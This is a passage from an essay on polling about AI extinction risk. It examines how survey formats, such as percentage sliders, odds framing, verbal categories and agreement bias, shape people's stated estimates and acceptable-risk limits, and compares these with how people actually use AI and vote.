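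In a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% said they would rather design AI with an "acceptable" balance of risk and benefit than pursue human-level AI directly. Nearly anyone would prefer an acceptable balance to an unacceptable one, and the result doesn't show what balance the members would consider acceptable.

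### Is the estimated risk above the limit?

The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is five times the risk that half of the Australians in SARA refused. If those Australians trusted the estimate, it seems they should consider the risk unacceptable. We can't tell whether the other half should, because their limit could be 2% or 20%.

Under the aviation standard of 150 expected deaths a year, the acceptable chance of extinction over a century would be about one in 550,000. The estimated risk of 5% is either five times or about 27,000 times too high, depending on which of SARA's answers we use as the threshold.

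It also depends on which harm people have in mind. The researchers' 5% includes permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that extinction may account for only a small part of it. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction alone at 0.38%. If SARA's respondents took "catastrophic" to mean extinction, their refusal of a 1% risk doesn't show that they would refuse a 0.38% risk.

The public's estimates are higher still. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After the sample was adjusted to represent the country, the median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%. Yet most Americans had not been demanding an end to AI research, and 68% worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives. Either they tolerate a risk that few regulators have considered,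 or the percentages they gave aren't literal estimates of the risk.

### Numbers that people can't tell apart

There is good reason to doubt the percentages people give. In Rethink Priorities' survey, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about 1%, though an estimated 13% of Americans would answer exactly zero and half would answer 15% or more. Two months earlier, when the same organization offered verbal answers instead, about 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". General worry about AI barely changed between the two surveys, so roughly one American in six would apparently describe a chance of 15% or more as "not at all likely".

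Other pollsters have tried other formats, with equally varied results.

| How pollsters asked about extinction | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: is it a risk in the next two decades? | 1,413 Australians, 2025 | 25% yes |
| Is it likely? | 3,008 US voters, 2026 | 27% likely |
| Agree or disagree that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | US adults, 2023 | 47.9% agree |
| How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 2,064 US adults, 2026 | 63% at least moderate |
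| Percentage chance by 2100 | 2,407 US adults, 2023 | Median 15% |

The Australian figure comes from the polling company Roy Morgan (2025). Taken literally, it means that three-quarters of Australians saw no risk at all, not even a one-in-a-billion chance. They probably meant that the risk was too small to worry about. If so, their answers reflect both how large they thought the risk was and how much risk they would tolerate, and we can't separate the two.

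The 47.9% comes from *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), in which 57.2% also agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. People tend to agree with the statements surveys give them. This tendency could skew the results of a survey on acceptable risk, whether it asks people to agree that "a small risk is worth taking" or that "no risk of extinction is acceptable".

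Scales marked in whole percentages can't record risks between 0% and 1%. The extinction question in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* used a slider from 0% to 100% in steps of 1%. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million had to choose between 0% and 1%, which is 10,000 times their estimate. The slider also started at zero, so a person who skipped the question by leaving it alone would give the same answer as someone certain that humanity would survive.

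A survey using that slider to ask for a maximum *acceptable* risk could not record most of the limits experts have proposed. The smallest limit above zero would be 1%, which allows 82 million expected deaths. Respondents would have to enter zero for both Russell's limit of one in 100 million and Kent's of one in a million billion.

Broad answer categories can be even worse. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares had co-written. Their lowest category was "under 5%", labeled "very unlikely or impossible", so someone who saw a 4% chance of extinction would choose the same answer as someone who considered it impossible.

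The audience was already worried before the talk, as people who choose to attend such an event tend to be. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% in about an hour. This was a move of one category, since the categories were 20 points wide. The average rose by only six points, and 61% gave the same answer both times.

People who knew only a little about the subject changed their minds the most. After the discussion, 60% of them gave a higher estimate and none gave a lower one. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, if an hour's discussion can change people's estimates this easily, it could probably also change the limits on the risk they would accept, and a talk by Bostrom might move them in the other direction.

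According to AI Impacts, Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, showed people examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in *X*". These answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages.

AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own 5% median, because a researcher who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. It adds that the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought hard about AI don't give lower numbers. This is a good defence against rounding errors, but it is less convincing if the percentage scale makes people think of everyday probabilities, like the chance of rain, because then they would choose 5% without having a smaller number in mind.

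A limit on acceptable risk could shift just as much. Dividing a 1% limit by a million gives one in 100 million, the limit Russell suggested in court. The same person could therefore seem reckless or cautious depending on whether a survey used percentages or odds. Comparing a limit given in percentages with an estimate given in odds would be meaningless, so researchers need to ask for both in the same form.

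Researchers could also test whether people's limits are stable. They could describe a benefit and ask half of the participants whether they would accept a 1-in-10 chance of extinction in return, then 1 in 100, and so on until they say yes. For the other half, the risk would start at one in a trillion and rise until they say no. If both groups stop at about the same point, the answers probably reflect something people believe. If one group stops at 1 in 1,000 and the other at one in a billion, the starting point has produced most of the result.

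Even a well-designed survey would have trouble interpreting answers from people who refuse any risk. Someone who says that no chance of extinction is acceptable may mean it as a principle, or may only mean that AI companies have no right to decide for them. It could help to ask whether they would accept a one-in-a-trillion risk to stop an epidemic. If they would, they do have a threshold, and it depends on the benefit.

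### Using AI while fearing it

The survey answers are unreliable, but Starr's method of looking at what people do may not show how much risk they accept from AI either, since many people who use it also worry about it. In the Minderoo Foundation's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright*, 58% of Australians reported using AI at home or at work, while 46% thought its risks outweighed its benefits and only 33% thought the reverse. The users and the people more worried about the risks could be largely separate groups, since the figures require an overlap of only 4%. But a YouGov poll of Americans found that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, and that people who never used them were less concerned.

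Using AI doesn't show that people accept a risk of extinction they reject in polls, because one person's decision to use it has almost no effect on that risk. A miner can escape the danger of the pit by leaving, but a student who gives up her chatbot loses a useful tool and faces practically the same chance of extinction. She therefore has good reason to keep using it even if she would vote to ban advanced AI.

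Choices that could affect the danger, such as votes in a referendum, would be better evidence. Voting in ordinary elections is a weaker test. *The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

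One interpretation, given in the title, is that these voters don't care. Some may have told the pollster something about extinction that they don't really believe, as people do when an answer has no consequences. Others may think neither party would do anything about AI, in which case it makes sense to vote on food prices.
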